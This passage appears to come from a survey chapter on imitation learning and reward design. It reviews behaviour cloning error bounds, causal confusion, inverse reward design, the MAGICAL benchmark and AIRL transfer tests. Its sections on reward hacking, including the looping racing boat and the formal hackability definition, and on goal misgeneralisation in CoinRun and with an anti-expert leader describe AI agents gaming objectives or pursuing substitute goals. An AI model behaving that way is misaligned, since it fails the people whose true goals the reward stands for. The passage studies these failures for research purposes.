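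$$p = \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

For a million policies, 1,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.01$, $p$ is about 0.018. With 99% confidence, the chosen policy departs from the teacher in fewer than 2% of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. The extra cost is at most 0.018 times the highest cost of a run. If each of 100 steps can cost 1, this bound is 1.8, and it grows linearly with $T$. If the only cost is 1 for a failed run, the bound is 0.018 for any $T$.

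Foster and colleagues prove similar results for much richer sets of policies trained with the logarithmic loss. They also show that consulting a deterministic teacher during training can't improve on these results in general without further assumptions.

However, this requires that the learner can represent the teacher's policy, and that the set of policies doesn't become harder to learn from as the task gets longer, as it would if every step needed its own policy. Bagnell calls the first of these assumptions "generally far too strict". A linear model that can't reproduce a human's steering exactly will keep making some mistakes however many laps it is trained on, which may be what happened in the kart game. The recordings also have to be clean. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that when the teacher's feedback is noisy, learning from recordings alone can depend exponentially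 on $T$, whereas learning by querying the teacher depends on it only polynomially.

Robots have a further problem, because their actions are usually continuous. A robot's steering angle never exactly matches the teacher's (it might be 2.31° instead of 2.30°), so every run departs from the teacher's behaviour at the first step and the argument above doesn't apply. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can then grow exponentially with $T$. For example, a 1-millimetre deviation that grows by 10% per step reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

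This can happen even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two possible systems, each with a teacher who keeps it stable, and recordings that don't reveal which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the teacher poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the teacher well makes one of the two systems unstable. In a simulation based on this construction, doing nothing and acting at random both eventually did better than every learned policy.

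The result applies to every method that learns only from the recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice. Inferring a reward therefore helps only if the learner also gets information about the dynamics. Some of the remedies are fairly simple, though. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations are spread out enough, and that action chunking, which means carrying out several predicted actions at once before predicting again, reduced the error in their simulation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking which states the data covers before blaming imitation, and notes that human demonstrations have solved tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods could not.

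### The brake light

A learner can also copy the right actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never starts to brake. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to rely on its view of the road, and drives well.

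Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes five times for 20 frames each. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, so it makes 10 mistakes, an error rate of 1%. The error rate is the same on held-out recordings, because the light goes with braking there too. But if errors are counted by whole runs, as in Foster and colleagues' analysis, the rule fails on every run in which the driver has to brake. A learner that had to match every frame would reject it. Neural networks usually end training with a small average error rather than none, and by that standard the rule may look perfectly good.

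De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the learner's input in three Atari games and two simple control tasks. For comparison, other learners received random noise in place of the previous action in the control tasks and unaltered images in the games. The learners given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted held-out actions better but scored lower.

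They also point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving simulator. A policy that saw the car's recent path scored better on held-out data than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove worse, covering 145 units of distance against 269 and having 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied a lot. This is a problem for robot designers because memory is often useful. Bagnell describes a drone, trained with DAgger to fly through a forest, that would dodge a tree, lose sight of it and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. He suggests adding memory, but a cloned policy with memory may learn to repeat its last action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem.

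To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of its inputs. They then either ask the teacher what to do in states where different subsets lead to different actions, or run the policies and compare their total scores. In the two control tasks, a few dozen scored runs brought the learner close to the performance it would have had without the misleading input. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to do this in one task and tens of thousands in the other. The scores are a form of reward, so a small amount of reward resolved an ambiguity in the demonstrations. In the Atari games, the scores helped but asking the teacher didn't. In all these tests, the experimenters had planted the misleading cue.

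Seven years later, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes causal confusion as an unsolved hazard. It gives a separate fix for each known case and no evidence that any of these fixes works for another. In one case, a car learns from its own speed that a stopped car stays stopped. Some researchers attribute such failures to the change in states described above and reject the causal label. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the misleading cue only does harm once the learner's own actions have changed how often it appears. More data doesn't always fix the problem either. The same paper describes a shortcut that reproduces the training target exactly, so additional recordings would never contradict it.

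Learned rewards can have the same fault. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports causal confusion in rewards learned from people's choices between pairs of runs. Researchers found it in three robot tasks, even when the reward was learned from many choices.

### When a written reward ranks behaviour wrongly

A designer who writes the reward can leave the brake light out of it, but may also leave out something important. Reward misspecification occurs when a written reward ranks some behaviour differently from how its designer would, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the reward is correct. In a well-known case of misspecification, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race.

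Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. A written reward $\tilde r$ and a true reward $r^*$ are hackable, over a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_P(\pi; \tilde r) < J_P(\pi'; \tilde r) \quad \text{and} \quad J_P(\pi; r^*) > J_P(\pi'; r^*)$$

An agent can raise its score on the written reward while making the actual outcome worse. In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. One designer writes a reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom, and another writes one that counts only the attic.

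| What the robot cleans | True value | Reward for attic and bedroom | Reward for attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic, if a coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attic-only reward is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the two other rooms. The reward for two rooms leaves out the kitchen, but it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It sometimes scores two outcomes equally when the owner prefers one, but it never reverses the owner's preference. If the robot may act at random, as in the last row, this reward becomes hackable, because the coin toss scores higher than cleaning the kitchen even though the owner would prefer the kitchen cleaned.

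Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the set of policies includes all random ones, a written reward that distinguishes between any policies is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Restricting the set to policies that score almost perfectly on the written reward doesn't avoid the problem. They conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values.

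This is too strict to guide practice, as they acknowledge. No one who trained a robot on the two-room reward would worry about the coin toss, since the best policy for that reward cleans both rooms. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimising the written reward leaves it with less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also distinguishes harm from catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase is harmful because having no robot would have been better, but it isn't catastrophic because it hasn't undone much of what people had built up before it arrived.

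Pan and colleagues, in experiments cited by Skalse and colleagues, deliberately used imperfect rewards and found hacking in five of nine settings. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of agents exploiting their objectives, reports that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes, and it advises against trusting a new one even after extensive testing.

Testing in one place can't find every loophole, because what counts as a loophole depends on what the agent is able to do. If the delivery robot's designer wanted it to avoid wet floors, the written reward still ranks the first building's two aisles correctly and reverses the correct order only in the second building.

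### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a robot shouldn't take a written reward literally outside the setting it was written for. Designers usually have a particular environment in mind and adjust the reward until it leads to good behaviour there. The robot should therefore treat the reward as evidence of what they want, and interpret it in light of that environment.

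The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass or dirt. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, $\tilde w$ the weights that the designer wrote, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature counts when a robot follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment $\tilde M$. The designer is more likely to write weights that lead to good results there:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)$$

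As in the Boltzmann model of a teacher, $\beta$ sets how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible true reward:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

$Z(w^*)$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. If the training environment has no lava, the lava count is zero for the written reward and every alternative, so the weight on lava drops out of both the numerator and $Z$. A robot that began with independent beliefs about each weight therefore learns a good deal about grass and dirt, but its belief about lava does not change.

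Uncertainty about the reward isn't enough to make the robot careful. Say it gets 1 for reaching the target and loses 0.1 per step, and that a cell of lava could be worth −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. The direct route has 5 steps and crosses one cell of lava, while the detour has 9 steps and crosses none. The direct route is worth −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, which averages 0.5, and the detour is worth 0.1. A robot that maximises the average therefore walks into the lava. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot draw a sample of possible rewards and choose the route whose worst case is best, which here is the detour.

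They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the written reward gave it an arbitrary weight. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took its reward literally might head for the false target, while the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors agreed on.

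In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers per cell instead of terrain labels, and the simulated designer did not account for lava. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than the literal one. All the methods did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mislabelled lava as the target before the robot could assess the risk.

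The method has clear limits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid a pot of gold. In a new building, where even the carpet and lighting may be unfamiliar, it might hardly move. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and it treats the designer's errors as random, though real designers may all forget the same things. The experiment also involved no human designers.

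### What a reward has in common with a demonstration

One of the approximations in *Inverse Reward Design* treats the written reward as a source of demonstrations. The robot works out what that reward would make it do in the training environment, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if a teacher had demonstrated this behaviour. $\beta$ acts as the number of these hypothetical demonstrations. On this view, a reward written with certain settings in mind is a limited sample of what its writer wants, much like a set of recordings made in those settings, and is subject to the ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning.

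The model overlooks one difference between written rewards and demonstrations. A designer can write a penalty for lava even if the training environment has none, whereas a teacher can't demonstrate avoiding lava that isn't there. The model would ignore that penalty because it made no difference to behaviour in training. The model therefore suits terms that the designer forgot or set carelessly, but it discards terms that the designer planned in advance. A robot would need to distinguish oversights from deliberate choices, most simply by asking the designer.

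Later work on reward design involves the designer again. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot combines them as independent evidence about one true reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a system that proposes new environments, choosing those where the designer's next reward should reveal the most. DAgger similarly consults a teacher about new states, but it finds those states by letting the learner make mistakes in them. A system that proposes environments can show the designer lava before any robot has touched it, but only if some of the environments it can choose from contain lava.

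## Experiments in simulated worlds: learning from demonstrations and testing elsewhere

Researchers have usually tested imitation methods in the same environment where they recorded the demonstrations, and an agent can pass such a test by memorising a route. In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) gave each task one demonstration setting and several test settings, most of which change a single feature of the world. If an agent's score drops when only the colours change, it was probably relying on colour.

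### The MAGICAL benchmark

The world is a flat, square workspace containing a small robot with a gripper, some blocks and some coloured goal regions. The simplest of the eight tasks is to drive the robot into a goal region. Others are to push a block into the opposite corner, fetch every block that matches a region's colour, or sort blocks by shape. The researchers recorded 25 demonstrations of each task, always from the same starting arrangement, and each agent learned from ten of them. The agents saw only images. Scores run from 0 for doing nothing to 1 for perfect performance.

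Toyer and colleagues chose the arrangements so that a person could work out the goal from a few demonstrations and then succeed in all the test settings. The two main methods they tried were behavioural cloning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Like adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, GAIL trains the agent against a classifier, but it produces only a policy. The agent practises only in the demonstration setting.

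| Setting | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| As demonstrated | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Friction and motor strength slightly changed | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Everything moved by up to 5% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New block shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New positions | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| New number of blocks, with new positions, colours and shapes | 0.08 | 0.09 |

These are averages over the tasks to which each change applies, and the tasks vary a lot. The agents hardly learned to sort blocks by colour even in the demonstration setting (0.16 and 0.12), so their failure to do it elsewhere isn't evidence about transfer. The last row leaves out the two easiest tasks, but the two methods scored 0.55 and 0.63 in the demonstration setting on the six tasks it covers, so the drop is real.

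### Which features the agents relied on

The task of driving into a region shows most clearly what an agent had learned, because the workspace contains only the robot and the region. Toyer and colleagues trained GAIL agents on it with two kinds of image. One kept the robot at the same point in the picture, and the other showed the whole workspace from a fixed position overhead.

| GAIL agent's view | As demonstrated | New positions | New colour |
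|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on the robot | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Fixed overhead | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Both agents were perfect in the demonstration setting. The overhead agent ignored the region's colour but rarely found the region in a new place, as we would expect if it had learned to drive to a particular spot. The robot-centred agent often found the region in a new place but usually failed when the colour changed. Toyer and colleagues watched robot-centred agents turn until the region was in the middle of the image and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is.

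The two agents had the same task and learning method, and the demonstrations fitted at least three goals: going to that place, going to that colour, or going to whatever region is present. A person would choose the third without thinking. The camera angle largely determined which of the wrong goals each agent came closer to.

A good score on one change can be misleading, so we have to read the scores together. When the task was to fetch the blocks that matched a region's colour, GAIL scored 0.94 as demonstrated and 0.93 with new shapes, but 0.31 with new colours and 0.21 with new positions. An agent that fetched blocks from memorised places would score in a similar way, because new shapes wouldn't affect it but new colours or positions would make it fail. The 0.93 therefore doesn't show that the agent had understood that shape didn't matter. In another task, where the robot had to find the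 one block whose colour didn't match its region and push it out, the agent always drove a similar forward arc, wherever it started.

### What augmentation and extra tasks repaired

Data augmentation means altering the training images at random so that the learner doesn't depend on their exact details. Toyer and colleagues shifted the images by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees, and added noise and small colour changes. When everything in the workspace moved by up to 5%, augmentation raised cloning's score from 0.37 to 0.56. When the objects were in entirely new positions, it raised the score only from 0.12 to 0.14.

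Nearly all of the benefit came from the shifts and rotations. Changing the colours in training did little for the colour test, perhaps because each hue rotated by at most 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, which isn't enough to turn a red block into a blue one. Larger changes might have helped in tasks where colour is irrelevant, but could have done harm where the robot has to match colours. To choose an augmentation, the designer has to know which features don't matter to the goal, and the demonstrations didn't supply that information.

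Training one network on all eight tasks at once didn't help much either. Cloning's score stayed at 0.14 for new positions and fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for new colours. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the network may have used colour to tell which task it was doing. GAIL's score fell even in the demonstration setting, from 0.72 to 0.37. The extra tasks gave the network eight times as many demonstrations, but each task still had only one starting arrangement.

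None of these agents trained on the benchmark's score, so MAGICAL doesn't show whether an agent given an explicit reward and trained in the same single arrangement would have learned the right goal. It also provides little evidence about inferred rewards, because Toyer and colleagues tried only one older method of that kind, and it learned at most one of the eight tasks. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) cites MAGICAL as evidence that inverse reinforcement learning overfits to the dynamics of the demonstrations. That is a misreading, because the main results are for copied policies, which slight changes in the dynamics hardly affected.

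### An ant with two disabled legs

The best-known test of an inferred reward changes the dynamics much more severely. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced it, along with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated four-legged "ant" learns to run forward from demonstrations. The experimenters then shrink and disable its two front legs. According to *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020), the disabled joints are about 150 times harder to move. The healthy ant runs sideways, but the disabled one has to turn to face the way it is going and crawl with its hind legs.

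| What the ant took to its new body | Practice in the new body | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy copied with GAIL | No | −58.8 |
| Reward inferred with AIRL | Yes | 130.3 |
| True reward | Yes | 315.5 |

Training with the inferred reward got the ant moving, whereas the copied policy didn't move it forward at all. But training with the true reward led to a score about 2.4 times as high as training with the inferred one. The scores are calculated using the true reward, which gives training with it an advantage, so the 185-point gap is best read as the performance lost by having to infer the reward from demonstrations.

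However, of the two ants that learned from demonstrations, only the one with the inferred reward practised in its new body. Fu and colleagues don't report the deciding control, a policy trained on the true reward in the healthy body and then carried over without practice. That policy would very probably have failed too, since it would have learned to run sideways on four working legs. The experiment therefore shows that a reward is useful to an agent that can practise again, but not that the other ant failed because it copied.

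The form of the reward also mattered. In a second test, the agent had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the experimenters moved a wall so that the agent had to go around it on the right instead of the left. Only AIRL with a reward that depended on the state alone consistently reached the goal. When the reward could also depend on the action, it encouraged the agent to take the old path, which the wall now blocked. In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward exactly, while the version that included actions did only slightly better than chance once the dynamics changed.

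Arnob points out that this restriction can lower performance when the setting doesn't change. On a standard running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on actions and 891.9 with a state-only reward. A designer would therefore have to know in advance that the agent would need its reward in another setting. A state-only reward also can't express a preference about how to act in a given state, but the true goal in these tests was simply to move forward or reach a place.

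Other papers also used the ant test, including *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *OPIRL* (2021), but AIRL's result has not been easy to reproduce. In *f-IRL* (2020), a new run of AIRL on the disabled ant scored below the published result. *oIRL* (2020) tested AIRL on two other changes to the ant. AIRL scored 134.3 when one leg was shortened, close to the original result, but −11.6 when all four legs were twice as long. Toyer and colleagues object that a goal like "run forward" is too trivial to test whether a learner has understood what a teacher wants.

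### When a learned reward is hard to learn from

An inferred reward can correctly specify the goal and still be of little use for training a new policy. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *BC-IRL* with a task in which a point has to move to the centre of a plane. They gave each method four demonstrations, one from each corner, and then trained a new policy on the learned reward from starting positions that the demonstrations didn't cover.

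AIRL's reward was high along the four demonstrated paths, which formed an X, and uniformly low everywhere else. A new agent that started between the arms of the X had no reward gradient to follow, and after 5 million training steps it finished at an average squared distance of 0.53 from the goal. With 15 million steps, it found the high-reward region and the distance fell to 0.08. So the reward peaked in nearly the right place but lacked a slope leading there, a kind of failure that the theorems about transfer don't cover.

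Older methods raise the reward around the demonstrated states. BC-IRL, the method that Szot and colleagues propose, instead trains a policy for one step on the current reward, compares the policy's actions with the teacher's, and adjusts the reward so that the next step will bring them closer together. The reward therefore has to guide a policy that is still exploring. In the same test, the BC-IRL reward formed a smooth bowl around the goal, and new policies finished at a squared distance of 0.04 from the goal.

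Some learned rewards failed even when nothing about the setting had changed. Guided cost learning, an older method, trained a policy and a reward together, and the policy reached the goal exactly. When Szot and colleagues used the finished reward to train a new policy, with the same starting positions and amount of practice, it ended at a squared distance of 2.07 from the goal. This is probably because a reward trained alongside a policy only has to correct the mistakes that policy is making at the time. By the end of training, the policy no longer makes the mistakes a new policy would, so the reward may no longer penalize them.

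BC-IRL had this problem too. In a version of the task with an obstacle, the policy trained alongside the reward finished at 0.08, but new policies finished at 0.62 from the original starting positions and 0.79 from new ones. These averages come from three runs that differed widely, and the new policies had only a third as much training, so the reward may not fully explain the gap. Still, a good policy at the end of training is weak evidence that the reward learned with it can train new policies.

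Szot and colleagues also tried two hand-written rewards in the obstacle task. One rewarded the agent for every step that brought it closer to the goal, and this worked better than BC-IRL's reward. The other rewarded the agent only for reaching the goal, and the agent made no progress. Both specified the correct goal, but an explicit reward, too, has to be one the agent can learn from in the new setting.

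### Carrying over the reward, the policy or both

Their larger experiment compares the kinds of transfer using a simulated robot arm that had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides, and the test targets came from larger cubes. An agent that carried over a reward trained a new policy in the test setting, while an agent that carried over a policy used it unchanged. The table gives success rates.

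| Test cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | BC-IRL policy | AIRL policy | Cloned policy | GAIL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.40 m | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 0.55 m | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

In the middle row, both rewards clearly did better than every policy. In the largest cube, AIRL's reward did no better than AIRL's unchanged policy, even though the agent with the reward had practised in the test setting. Practice therefore can't fully explain BC-IRL's lead, since the agent with AIRL's reward could practise too. The difference between 0.34 and 0.76 came from the quality of the reward.

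The copied policies did better than their place in the table suggests. Only about 5% of the largest cube's volume lies inside the demonstrated one, yet cloning reached 35% of the targets, so it must have learned something about reaching that applied beyond the recorded examples. More recordings of the same kind might not have helped much, since BC-IRL's reward did about as well in the largest cube with 5 demonstrations (0.69) as with 100 (0.76), given how much the runs varied.

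An agent that takes both its policy and its reward to a new setting can do worse than one that takes only one of them. Taking both made little difference for BC-IRL but could greatly reduce AIRL's success. In a version of the 0.25-metre test that left out the demonstrated region, AIRL's unchanged policy succeeded 74% of the time. After further training on AIRL's own reward, it succeeded only 5% of the time. A new policy trained on that reward succeeded almost every time, so the reward can't simply have been wrong. Szot and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it shows that further training on a learned reward can destroy an ability the agent already had.

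No agent in the robot-arm experiment trained on the true reward, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 24% of failures in the largest cube came from inferring the reward and how much from the difficulty of the task.

### Choosing the mazes

Kleine Buening and colleagues let the learner choose the settings for its demonstrations, which none of the learners described so far could do. In their example, a maze has three goal squares and some squares of lava, and the teacher always walks to the nearest goal. If the maze never changes, the teacher never visits the other two goals, so more demonstrations will not reveal them. Moving the walls makes a different goal the nearest. After three demonstrations in three well-chosen mazes, the learner had located all the goals and most of the lava.

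To choose the next maze, the algorithm looks for the dynamics $P$ that solve

$$\max_{P}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\max_{\pi'} J_P(\pi'; r) - J_P(\pi; r)\right]$$

where the average is over the rewards that the learner still considers possible. The expression in brackets is the shortfall, or loss, of a policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. The algorithm finds the policy with the smallest average loss in each maze and then picks the maze where even this loss is large.

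Suppose the delivery robot gives equal weight to the three explanations of why the teacher kept right: a rule, a wet floor and a shorter route. In the first building, the right-hand aisle is best under all three, so the robot can use it with no expected loss, and another demonstration there would waste the teacher's time. In the second building, its average loss would be 0.47 on the left, 0.33 in the middle and 0.2 on the right. Since even the smallest loss is above zero, the algorithm would ask for a demonstration there. It wouldn't choose a building where deliveries were impossible, because every policy would be equally bad and the loss would be zero.

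The active method of Villin and colleagues is a later development of this approach. Both require someone who can build or find the settings the algorithm selects, and a teacher willing to give demonstrations in them.

### Newer experiments: failures and varied teachers

The two newest experiments use mazes and traffic instead of MAGICAL or the disabled ant, so their scores can't be compared directly with the older ones. MAGICAL's figures come from small networks trained from scratch on ten demonstrations, so they shouldn't be taken as a limit on what a large pretrained model could do today.

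In *TW-CRL*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) placed traps in a maze. An agent that entered a trap could never reach the goal. They provided 35 successful demonstrations, all ending in the same grid cell. GAIL, AIRL and an older method learned rewards that were high only in the demonstrated states, and none of them identified the traps. TW-CRL also learns from the agent's own failures. It labels each run as a success or a failure and gives the strongest positive or negative values to the states near the end of the run.

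When the goal could appear anywhere in the maze rather than only in the demonstrated cell, TW-CRL's average return fell from 253 to 221, while GAIL's fell from 159 to 55. The agents practised with the new goal positions, so these results measure how well they adapt with practice rather than how they would perform at first. TW-CRL also had labels of success or failure that the other methods lacked. Such a label is a simple explicit reward, so TW-CRL's lead over GAIL is evidence for combining demonstrations with a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning without demonstrations did worse than TW-CRL in the same mazes, even when TW-CRL learned from only successful runs or only failed ones.

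Another way to add variety is to record teachers who want different things. If people with different destinations all avoid the same patch of floor, something about the patch is probably the reason. In *Do as the Romans Do*, Chang, Kyi and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build GRID, a method that splits each teacher's reward into a part that all the teachers share and a part specific to that teacher. They tested it in a motorway simulator with three teachers, who all wanted to drive fast without crashing but preferred different lanes.

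An agent trained on the shared part scored 34.7 on the true shared reward, compared with 29.8 for cloning and 28.8 for AIRL. It lasted 37.9 steps before crashing, compared with an average of 33.0 for the teachers. The cloning and AIRL agents drifted towards the middle of the three preferred lanes, as we would expect from learners that blend conflicting demonstrations. However, GRID is given the teachers' rewards, whereas cloning and AIRL have to learn from the teachers' behaviour. Chang and colleagues leave the harder problem of finding the shared part from demonstrations alone to future work.

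Chang and colleagues then trained every agent to prefer a fourth lane, which none of the teachers had favoured. This extra training gave no reward for speed or safety, so the agents had to retain what they already knew. The researchers also added two agents that had trained on true rewards.

| Agent | Earlier training | Score for speed and safety | Share of the maximum run spent in the new lane |
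|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | Shared part of the teachers' rewards | 34.9 | 35% |
| Wrong specialist | True reward, but for another lane | 34.0 | 30% |
| Cloning | Demonstrations by all three teachers | 29.9 | 27% |
| AIRL | Demonstrations by all three teachers | 24.3 | 19% |
| Right specialist | None | 22.1 | 23% |

The right specialist had the complete and correct reward for the new task but got the lowest score for speed and safety. It started from scratch and got only as much practice as the others got in their extra training, which wasn't enough to learn to drive. The wrong specialist, which had already learned to drive by pursuing a different lane, did about as well as GRID, given the margins of error. In this experiment, what an agent had already practised mattered more than whether its reward was exactly right from the start.

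## Experiments in simulated worlds: correct rewards and the goals agents learn from them

An agent trained on exactly the right reward can still learn the wrong goal. A reward shapes a policy only through the situations the agent meets in training. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in all of those situations, they earn the same reward, and something else determines which of them the agent pursues elsewhere. The delivery robot that practised in one building and kept turning right in the next was an invented example, but real trained networks have also learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

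### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a figure starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the monsters and went to the right end, but it generally ignored the coin.

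This failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a substitute goal that matched the reward only in training. The agent played the levels as competently as before but scored poorly on the reward it had trained on, whereas an agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores well on it. Its skills carried over because the 100,000 training levels varied in almost everything, and it learned a substitute goal because the coin's position never varied.

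People can disagree about whether an agent is "competently pursuing the wrong goal", so Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test. For a given run, it compares the probability that the agent was trying to maximise some reward with the probability that a fixed rule was turning each observation into an action without any goal. A run counts as goal misgeneralisation if it scores badly but the first explanation is more probable. On artificial runs in a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a run heading for the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, against 0.07 for a run that wandered at random after leaving a memorised path. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

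Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent be able to do the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task after a little extra training. They repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and got the same result. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score, so it must have been picking up coins only when they happened to be in its path.

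### Carrying over the reward or the policy

CoinRun's reward is as correct in the test levels as in the training levels, but the agent was tested with a fixed policy. If it had been trained again on the same reward with the coins in their new places, it would have learned to go for the coin, as agents trained on random coin positions do. If anything, this supports Ng and Russell's claim that rewards transfer better than policies. The CoinRun result is evidence against a different assumption, that a policy trained on a reward contains that reward.

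Langosco and colleagues trained an agent's two networks together on a correct reward, and each network learned a different wrong goal. One network, the actor, chooses the actions, and the other, the critic, predicts how much reward is still to come. When the researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin, its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall.

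Optimising a reward again is also easier in a game than elsewhere. The program that runs CoinRun tracks the coin's position, so it can give the correct reward in any level. A physical robot would need a detector to recognise the coin, and a detector trained only on coins beside walls might have learned to recognise the wall instead. Optimising again doesn't help if the reward is wrong, and a reward inferred from recordings made in a single setting may be wrong.

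None of the CoinRun experiments trained an agent from demonstrations on the same levels, so they can't show whether rewards or demonstrations would have worked better. Recordings of a player who always finds the coin at the far right would also be consistent with both goals, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level.

### Following the wrong leader

Langosco and colleagues built their levels to produce this failure, but Shah and colleagues also report a case in an agent developed for another purpose. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes an agent that can learn from a companion within a single episode. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape and must visit a set of coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gets a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for a wrong one, and it can see the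 rewards it has received.

During training, an expert bot that knows the order is sometimes present and may disappear partway through. The agent gets no reward for following the bot, although a separate part of the training makes its network predict the bot's position. The agent still learns to follow the bot and to remember the route after the bot has gone.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. We would want the agent to follow it at first, notice the penalty and start exploring. Instead, the agent kept following the anti-expert and collected one penalty after another. It scored far worse than a random policy, which would usually have ended near zero. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck, so here the competent failure led to a lower score than the incompetent one.

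The agent trained on an explicit reward but learned to copy demonstrations. Its policy was fixed at test time, so penalties were only another input and did not change the policy. In training, the bot always knew the right order, so the agent had no occasion to learn that penalties could mean its leader was wrong. The training varied the environment at random, a method called domain randomisation, but did not vary the bot's reliability. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn when to copy.

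### Which substitute goal an agent learns

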